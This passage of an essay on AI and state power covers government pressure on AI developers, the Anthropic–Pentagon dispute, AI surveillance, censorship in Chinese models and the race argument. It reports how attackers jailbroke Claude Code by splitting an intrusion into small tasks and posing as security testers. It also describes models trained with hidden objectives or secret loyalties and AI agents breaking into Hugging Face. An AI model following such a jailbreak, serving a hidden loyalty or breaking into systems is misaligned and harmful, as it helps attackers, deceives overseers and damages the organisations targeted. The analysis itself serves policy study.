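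Officials can also punish a company without citing a security law. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later, regulators halted the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant Group, which would have raised about $37 billion. Trading was due to begin in two days. State-backed investors have taken 1 percent stakes, known as golden shares, in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

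A Chinese company can sue a government agency, but the Administrative Litigation Law excludes cases over acts of state in national defence and foreign affairs, and the Communist Party supervises the courts. Companies have sometimes pushed back outside court. In January 2015 Alibaba publicly accused a senior official at the commerce regulator of misconduct, and the regulator withdrew a report criticising the company. Alibaba won that dispute through its standing, but the treatment of its founder, Jack Ma, five years later suggests that a company can lose such standing quickly.

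Establishing that Beijing can direct AI developers is easier than finding out how often it does. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, in which case Beijing would not have needed to order it to.

### The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use

The best-documented American case began as a contract negotiation. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding.

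The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can legally buy commercial data about people's movements without a warrant. A model that could combine such data for millions of people might make lawful mass surveillance practical.

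On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

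Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it up to six months. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to the military.

Anthropic had little practical control over the uses it was trying to prevent. Its limits on the Pentagon were purely contractual, and it could not see how the department used Claude or shut down a model once the department had it. The government can also go to another supplier if one refuses. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal as Anthropic was losing its position. OpenAI said its deal contained protections, which Amodei dismissed to his staff as "safety theater". Competition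 can thus weaken a company's resistance to its government, just as it weakens a promise to delay a release.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures before her in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. The government's only support for applying that definition to Anthropic was a four-page memorandum. Two days later, its author emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

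Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but not to punish Anthropic across the economy for criticising it. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) accepts that courts should review such decisions but argues that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". There is a good democratic case for letting officials decide what the military buys, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei, but it doesn't justify ordering contractors to stop using Claude for unrelated work.

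The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on the second designation, ruling two to one on September 25 that the Pentagon had acted reasonably. The majority feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin had found that Anthropic could not shut down a deployed model, but a model trained to refuse certain tasks might refuse a commander's request without anyone at the company intervening. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

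The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic out of the military contracts that the second law covers, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It warned in its petition that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

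Anthropic also had public allies. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Staff of Anthropic's direct competitors could tell a court that their government was wrong, and it is hard to imagine engineers at Alibaba doing the same for DeepSeek.

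### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 was harder to contest. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Officials had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. On June 12, the department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

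Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product "over safety". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the method had exposed some software flaws and, in one case, produced code to exploit one. Anthropic says every model it tested could produce the same code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

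Outsiders had no published standard for judging whether Sacks or Anthropic was right. If Sacks was, the government acted within three days of a release to stop a company from putting revenue ahead of safety, much faster than any law in force could have done. On Anthropic's account, officials withdrew a product worldwide over a fault that its competitors' products shared. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce regularly sends private letters requiring a licence for particular exports, usually of chip technology to China, but had never used one this broadly.

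The letter's legal basis was weak. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter covered foreigners from every country but cited a rule about military intelligence users in a short list of countries. It's also doubtful that answering a user's question over the internet exports a model, because the user never receives the weights and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

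A weak legal basis may not help a company if no court will examine it. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), a case about files for 3D-printed guns, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that Congress had in effect made the Commerce Department's export-control decisions unreviewable. That court covers California, where Anthropic is based. A company might still bring a constitutional claim, but Anthropic negotiated instead. Another company, Legion Legaltech, filed the June 23 lawsuit.

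The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". OpenAI was also under pressure. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

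### What a company can contest

| Government action | Where a company can contest it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's ban across federal agencies, Hegseth's order to contractors and the first designation | Federal court in San Francisco | Anthropic won most of its claims |
| Second Pentagon designation | Federal appeals court in Washington | Anthropic lost 2–1 and asked for a rehearing |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | Mainly in talks with the Commerce Department | Commerce lifted it after Anthropic changed its safeguards and made commitments |
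| A security order from Beijing | Mainly in private talks with officials | No public record of an AI developer defeating one |

The US and Chinese governments can both damage a company before explaining why. The main difference is that a US company can more safely challenge the government afterwards. Anthropic refused in public, obtained the government's internal documents and persuaded a judge to block the broadest measures within weeks. A Chinese developer that received a secret request for help could do none of this safely. The developer's country therefore matters a great deal for this first route to authoritarian use.

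But the American protection is incomplete. It worked best against open retaliation and worst when officials used national security powers or a confidential letter. It also depended on a company willing to risk billions of dollars in revenue. A smaller developer with one large government customer might have accepted the Pentagon's terms, and the public might never have learned of the dispute.

### What governments gain from buying AI

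The best evidence that AI helps a government suppress protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts. They found that local authorities bought significantly more facial recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

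It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because places that expect trouble may buy more cameras. The economists got around this by using the weather, which affects how much people protest and which officials can't control. In areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition, weather that normally favours protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. This suggests that the technology discouraged people from protesting, though those areas might also differ in other ways, such as being wealthier or better policed. The researchers tested for some of these differences.

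Companies that won the contracts also released about 49 percent more software products over the next two years, including products for commercial customers. Repression and innovation can therefore support each other, contrary to the hope that authoritarian control will hold back a country's AI industry. The study covers facial recognition, though, and a language model may help police in different ways, such as reading private messages or summarising a suspect's life.

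Chinese companies also sell this technology abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a companion paper by the same economists, counted 201 Chinese export deals for facial recognition and 128 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, and more so in years of unrest. The economists found no such pattern in American AI sales. They could not tell how much of the pattern in Chinese sales came from Beijing's policy and how much from Chinese companies selling cheap products they had already developed for their own government.

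American technology companies have supplied repressive governments too. An Associated Press investigation in September 2025 found that they had helped design and build much of China's surveillance system. In a 2019 survey for the Carnegie Endowment, Steven Feldstein found Chinese surveillance technology in 63 countries and American technology in 32. He also found that just over half of advanced democracies used AI for surveillance. The buyer's laws, much more than the seller's country, determine whether a camera network is used to find missing children or to identify protesters.

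### State-linked users of American models

Governments can use a model without buying it openly. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would track the travel of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and compare it with police records. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone built the system.

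In November 2025, Anthropic described a more advanced case, in which a group it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The attackers split the operation into small tasks and told the model that they worked for a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences.

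In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. The user later asked it to edit reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. The user's notes also described efforts to intimidate Chinese dissidents abroad, in one case by posing as American immigration officials.

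These reports show that a developer in a democracy can detect and ban some repressive users when the model runs on its own servers, but not how many it misses. The companies choose which cases to publish, and they may find it easier to report Chinese misuse than misuse by their own government or a large customer. The February case suggests that a refusal may only send the user elsewhere.

### Political censorship in Chinese models

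A developer's country most directly affects what its models will discuss. Chinese regulators require public chatbots to reflect certain political values, and Chinese developers build those values into their models. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, so filters on the company's website cannot explain the difference.

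In a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu tested several Chinese and American models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused to answer 36 percent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models refused less than 3 percent. The gap between Chinese and American models was larger than the gap between questions in Chinese and in English. Censored Chinese text in the training data might explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

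How much some models censor still depends on the language. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it found the model heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An American company testing it only in English could easily miss the censorship.

Political training may affect tasks unrelated to politics. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19 percent of the time when the request was neutral, and 27 percent of the time when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental effect of training the model to treat subjects like Tibet negatively, rather than deliberate sabotage.

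Anyone who downloads the weights can reduce the censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek R1 to answer questions the original avoided. This limits Beijing's influence over foreign companies that retrain the model, though most users will run it unchanged. American officials also try to shape models' politics. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. That order applies only to government purchases, whereas China's rules cover every public chatbot.

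### Seizing power in a democracy

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that democratic institutions may not be enough to prevent the most extreme abuse of AI. Their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, for the research organisation Forethought, considers how a small group could seize power, even in an established democracy. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who seizes power needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who may refuse.
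2. Future AI systems could do much of those people's work in fighting, hacking, surveillance and administration.
3. A few political leaders or company executives may control the most capable systems and be able to make them personally loyal.
4. A small group could therefore seize power without the cooperation it needed in the past.

South Korea illustrates the first premise. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators got inside and voted the declaration down within hours. Some commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag the legislators out, orders that an army of obedient machines would have followed.

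Davidson and his co-authors worry about three routes to such obedience. A leader could openly replace officials with AI systems that answer only to that leader. Someone inside a company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and that loyalty might survive when other institutions adopted the model. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI capabilities for planning, weapons design or cyberattacks to themselves.

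Davidson and his co-authors are writing about AI systems that surpass human experts, so the limits of current AI mainly affect how soon the danger might arrive. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and a coup would require systems that worked under pressure against determined opponents. But the contracts and habits that determine who controls such systems may form before the systems are that capable.

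Competition between developers might also make people safer by protecting against a coup. If several companies and agencies have equally strong systems, none can easily overpower the others. Competition would help less if one developer gained a large lead by automating its research, or if a president controlled the systems the armed forces relied on, whichever companies had built them.

Secret loyalties would be difficult to hide in a company with hundreds of researchers, and auditors can look for them. In an experiment published in March 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. A government or company that wants to rule out secret loyalties would therefore need much more access than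 outside testers usually get.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, and that several groups, rather than one office, oversee the most powerful systems. Hegseth would object that training models to refuse lets unelected executives decide which orders the military's software follows. A legislature could answer this objection by writing the limits into law and letting courts interpret them. No such law existed in the Pentagon dispute, so the limits came from a company's terms of service.

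For this third route, being based in a democracy gives a developer a real but uncertain safety advantage. Courts and a free press can expose an abuse early, and soldiers in a democracy have more reason to refuse an illegal order. But these protections weaken if officials no longer need the soldiers. An authoritarian ruler has fewer checks to remove, though even he depends on people who might turn against him.

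### Why a safe model can still serve repression

An aligned model does what the people responsible for it intend, which could include identifying every participant in a protest. The model could do this accurately, stay within its instructions and shut down on request, so it would pass every test for loss of control while doing great harm.

Better alignment could make repression easier. A police force can't rely on a system that produces false evidence or doesn't follow orders, so unreliability crudely limits authoritarian use. Work that prevents loss of control removes that limit for all users, including authoritarian governments.

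Developers can train a model to refuse requests to help with repression, but such refusals have two weaknesses. First, many of the individual tasks look harmless, such as translating posts, matching names or fixing a database. The attackers who split their operation into small pieces exploited this weakness in Claude. Second, a model that rejects its operators' orders on moral grounds is harder to correct if its judgement is wrong. A developer has to decide which orders a model should refuse without making it generally disobedient, and a technical measure of alignment can't settle that question.

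### Open weights and foreign sales

The assumption that models from a democracy are less likely to serve repression, common among people who want American companies to lead, is weakest for open-weight models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama for military intelligence work. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no way to stop them. In February 2025 OpenAI described a Chinese-origin tool, apparently running on Llama, for monitoring protests and political posts in the West. OpenAI found out only because someone had also used ChatGPT to debug the tool's code.

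Selling access to a closed model keeps more control with the developer, but it also gives the developer a reason not to examine closely how customers use it. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a large data centre project in the United Arab Emirates, an authoritarian state. Two months later Wired published a memo in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the Gulf, and accepted that this would probably enrich dictators. He argued that Anthropic could not stay at the frontier without such money. Commercial pressure thus influenced the decision even though Anthropic presents resistance to authoritarianism as part of its purpose.

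Companies sometimes turn such customers away. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to businesses with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. But a large foreign government may insist on running a model on its own secure servers, as the Pentagon did. Anthropic could not see what its own government was doing with Claude, and it would be no better able to monitor a foreign government.

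## The argument for keeping a democratic lead

People who accept that American companies and officials can abuse AI may still want democracies to build the most powerful systems first. Their reason has less to do with the safety of any one product than with the balance of power between states. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone will soon build AI powerful enough to dominate other countries, whatever any one country does.
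2. The world would be much worse off if an authoritarian state led in this technology than if a democracy did.
3. If democracies slowed down, an authoritarian state, in practice China, would take the lead.
4. Democracies should therefore stay ahead.

### Aschenbrenner and Amodei

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, made the best-known version of the argument in 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He expected AI to be able to do any remote job by about 2027. AI would then take over AI research and, according to the forum post *Summary of Situational Awareness*, produce vastly superhuman systems about a year later. In a chapter called "The Free World Must Prevail", he argues that these systems would give their owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that China could compete for it. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*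 (Dubach, 2026) quotes him describing the stakes as "whether liberal democracy survives, whether the CCP survives".

Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead is good for safety, because a country that is well ahead can use some of its lead time to make its systems controllable. In a close race, either side would risk falling behind if it did this.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, bases his version of the argument on computer chips. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes his prediction that if China obtained millions of advanced chips, both it and the United States would have extremely powerful AI. China might then pull ahead by devoting more talent and money to military uses. Without the chips, he predicted, China would fall behind, at least for a while. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called stopping AI, or even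 slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on developing it.

In May, Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead because they tightened chip controls, adopted AI faster and stopped Chinese developers from training on American models' answers. In the other, China is close to the frontier and the two sides are in a "destabilizing neck-and-neck" race. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic therefore both want a wide lead, which is different from wanting everyone to go as fast as possible.

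### Is powerful AI inevitable?

Critics answer that frontier AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and data centres that are hard to hide. Governments could limit both. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew four to five times a year, while better methods made each unit of computing about three times as effective each year. If governments had frozen the size of training runs and methods had kept improving at that rate, five years of progress would have taken about 12 years.

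A freeze would buy less time now that AI speeds up the research. If methods improved tenfold a year, five years of progress would take about eight years under a freeze. Developers might also split their training among many smaller sites to avoid detection. Governments could probably delay very powerful AI by several years if they cooperated, but preventing it for good is much less likely.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, questions whether China is in this race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he found little evidence that the Chinese government was pursuing superintelligence to dominate the United States. He warned that Americans who acted as though it were might start the race they feared.

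Chinese companies have moved closer to the frontier since then, and some of their staff feel that they are racing. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, who wrote that if he delayed his company's training, other companies' models would develop anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He was describing competition between companies rather than a government project, which fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's account. But companies competing for customers could still give China very powerful AI, whether or not its leaders sought it.

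### Would an authoritarian lead be much worse?

A government that already uses AI for repression could use more powerful systems to make its rule permanent, because it would no longer depend on soldiers and officials who might disobey.

People concerned about AI risk have debated on internet forums whether Chinese control would be worse than American control. Those who prefer an American lead point to the detention of Uyghurs, the one-child policy and China's severe pandemic lockdowns. They also argue that a society with open debate is more likely to discover its own moral mistakes, which would matter greatly if one country's values shaped the distant future. One participant argues that the problem is China's system of government rather than its culture, since democratic Taiwan shares much of that culture.

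Others reply that China has lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty and fought fewer wars than the United States in recent decades. Some suggest that a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have less reason to police speech. That is a weak reason for optimism, since authoritarian governments have seldom relaxed control even when secure.

A better objection is that both countries might change radically. The argument assumes that an American lead would leave a democracy in control, but a few American executives or politicians could use the same systems to seize power. The choice would then be between two small groups. Liu doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI cheaply and openly, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it.

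It's also unclear what a lead would achieve. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei doesn't do enough to demonstrate the danger of a Chinese lead. Bauschard asks which capabilities the leader would be ahead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model doesn't win a war by itself, because manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant, there would be little reason to assume that the United States still controlled it.

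Aschenbrenner could answer that a small lead would grow quickly once AI did most AI research. That would make even a lead of a few months decisive, but it would also leave very little time to find out whether the new systems were safe.

### Would slowing down hand over the lead?

The American lead averaged about seven months up to the end of 2025 and may have shrunk since. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-month American pause would use up nearly all of it. This is good evidence against a long pause by one side.

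If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would probably slow down a little too. Part of their progress comes from training on the answers of American models, so they would have less to copy. American chip restrictions also limit them. A short delay might therefore shrink the American lead by less than the length of the delay, though nobody knows how much less.

The premise also assumes that China would refuse to slow down in return. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) agrees that China would reject any agreement that kept it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle China's progress in order to get a deal that binds both sides. Each government would also need a way to check that the other was complying.

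### Racing to the Precipice

Even if all three premises are true, trying to stay ahead can make an accident more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows how, using a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its speed is c − s, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

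Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader wins with safety s, the other team can expect a value of (1 − e)s. It would rather win itself, provided that its own AI would be safe with a probability above (1 − e)s, so it is willing to cut its safety to that level. The leader stays in front only if its advantage, Δ, is at least s − (1 − e)s, which equals es. The safest level it can afford is therefore

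s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can afford complete safety if e is 0.2. If e is 0.5, its AI has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster, and if e is 1, the chance is 80 percent.

The model therefore supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a wide lead leaves room for safety. But a policy that widens the lead may also increase hostility. If chip controls raised the lead, Δ, from 0.2 to 0.3 and hostility, e, from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall slightly, from 0.4 to 0.375.

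The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know about each other. The table gives the average chance of disaster with two teams whose capabilities could be anything from 0 to 1.

| What the teams know | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 50% | 0% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

This race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, because teams that find they are close together cut safety to get ahead. That is a reason for caution about publishing who is ahead. It doesn't apply to inspections of how careful each developer is, because in the model, teams can't make or check a promise to be safe.

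The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that there is only one winner and that safety work never attracts customers or makes a product more useful. It's better evidence about whether hostility raises or lowers the risk than about how large the risk is.

Several critics think the argument for a democratic lead creates some of this hostility. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and provoke a response. *Against Aschenbrenner* draws on Nathan Sears's argument that countries failed to remove threats to humanity in the 20th century because they put national security first. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that treating AI as a winner-takes-all contest raises the risk of conflict, possibly over Taiwan.

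Believing that an AI race would be dangerous doesn't require believing that China is harmless. Someone can consistently be alarmed by both the race and the prospect of losing it.

### When is hurrying worth the risk?

A simple calculation can combine the two dangers. Suppose a democratic lead is worth 1, an authoritarian lead v, and loss of control 0. Here v corresponds to 1 − e in the race model. The numbers below are illustrative.

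If democracies hurry, they have a 90 percent chance of leading, but there is a 20 percent chance that people lose control of AI. If democracies take more care, those chances fall to 60 and 10 percent. At first, assume that the risk of losing control is the same whoever leads. The expected values are

Hurry: 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1v) = 0.72 + 0.08v

Care: 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4v) = 0.54 + 0.36v

If an authoritarian lead is half as good as a democratic one (v = 0.5), hurrying scores 0.76 and taking care scores 0.72. At v = 0.8, hurrying scores 0.78 and taking care scores 0.83. The two options tie at about v = 0.64, so two people who agree about every probability could still disagree about whether to hurry if they value an authoritarian lead differently.

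| Assumption | Hurry | Care | Care is better if v is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is the same whoever leads | 0.72 + 0.08v | 0.54 + 0.36v | 0.64 |
| Loss of control is twice as likely under an authoritarian lead | 0.72 + 0.06v | 0.54 + 0.32v | 0.69 |
| Loss of control is twice as likely under a democratic lead | 0.54 + 0.08v | 0.48 + 0.36v | 0.21 |
| The risk is the same, but care keeps an 80% chance of a democratic lead | 0.72 + 0.08v | 0.72 + 0.18v | 0 |

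Accidents may be more likely under an authoritarian lead, because officials might conceal early warnings and because China started behind, so any lead it gained would probably be narrow and leave both sides in a close race. But doubling the accident risk under an authoritarian lead moves the tie only from 0.64 to 0.69. In this example democracies usually lead whichever policy they choose, so their accident rate matters much more, and doubling it moves the tie to 0.21.

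The bottom row shows how much the result depends on how far taking care lowers the chance of a democratic lead. If the chance falls only from 90 to 80 percent, taking care is better for any v above zero. People who expect a slowdown to reduce the lead only slightly can therefore favour one even if they think a Chinese lead would be terrible.

A democratic lead may also be worth less than 1, because someone could abuse it. If it's worth 0.7, the value of v at which the two options tie in the top row falls to about 0.45. On the other hand, someone who considers permanent tyranny as bad as losing control would set v at 0. With a democratic lead worth 1 again, hurrying would then be clearly better in the top row, by 0.72 to 0.54.

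### Who profits from the argument

An AI company that says democracies must stay ahead is giving a reason to keep building its own products, and it can use the same argument to ask for restrictions on foreign competitors. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

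Some of Anthropic's requests serve its interests more plainly than others. Jones (2026) examined the company's May paper and found that its proposals on chips would mainly enforce existing controls and close loopholes. Anthropic also asked for action against training on American models' answers, an unsettled area of law that it was trying to define. Jones judged the call to export American AI to be the most clearly self-interested request.

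Calling for a slowdown can also serve a leading company. In Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, says leading companies want to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for others. The newspaper notes that Amodei published his September essay a day after news of Anthropic's plans for a huge stock market listing. Zhang thinks the essay could help the company present slower growth as responsible leadership.

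Such motives don't make the argument false, since people can profit from claims that are true. Those on the other side have interests too. Nvidia would earn more if it could sell its best chips to China, and Global Times, which defends Chinese companies against American restrictions, is run by the Chinese state.

A company's motive matters most where outsiders have to take its word, such as on how large its lead is or how carefully it would use the time that lead provides. Anyone can examine the claim that authoritarian governments use AI for repression, but the claim that a particular company should win deserves much more suspicion, especially now that leading developers have weakened their promises to pause.

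### The call for a slowdown in September 2026

Amodei changed his position on slowing down within nine months. On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of misbehaving AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

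Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check the company's promises. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, whatever other companies did.

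He still wanted to preserve the American lead, so he also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. This resembles the bottom row of the table, with chip controls meant to make caution easier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first.

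Amodei's rivals quickly supported him. According to Global Times, Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, writes that the call for a slowdown is gaining traction among the heads of some of the world's largest AI companies. Axios reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it.

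Their support required little sacrifice at first. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and Global Times cites the Wall Street Journal's observation that Anthropic hadn't slowed its own work. That criticism weakened in November, when Anthropic delayed its next model.

### Beijing and Trump respond

Stan reports that Chinese commerce ministry officials said the essay confirmed an American drive for "technological hegemony". The foreign ministry warned on September 14 that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper global AI governance. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China to cooperate while trying to slow the country down and openly seeking to widen the American lead.

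In a 2026 letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a freelance policy adviser similarly argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". The adviser cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat.

Beijing's response supports Salib's view that China won't agree to stay behind, but it doesn't show that China would reject every slowdown. Amodei had combined a request for cooperation with restrictions on China alone, and a government could object to those restrictions and still accept equal limits.

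During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) adds that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. David Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic.

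Amodei writes that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to his plan for independent evaluators. But Trump objected to measures that might make the United States lose its lead.

### Talks between the United States and China

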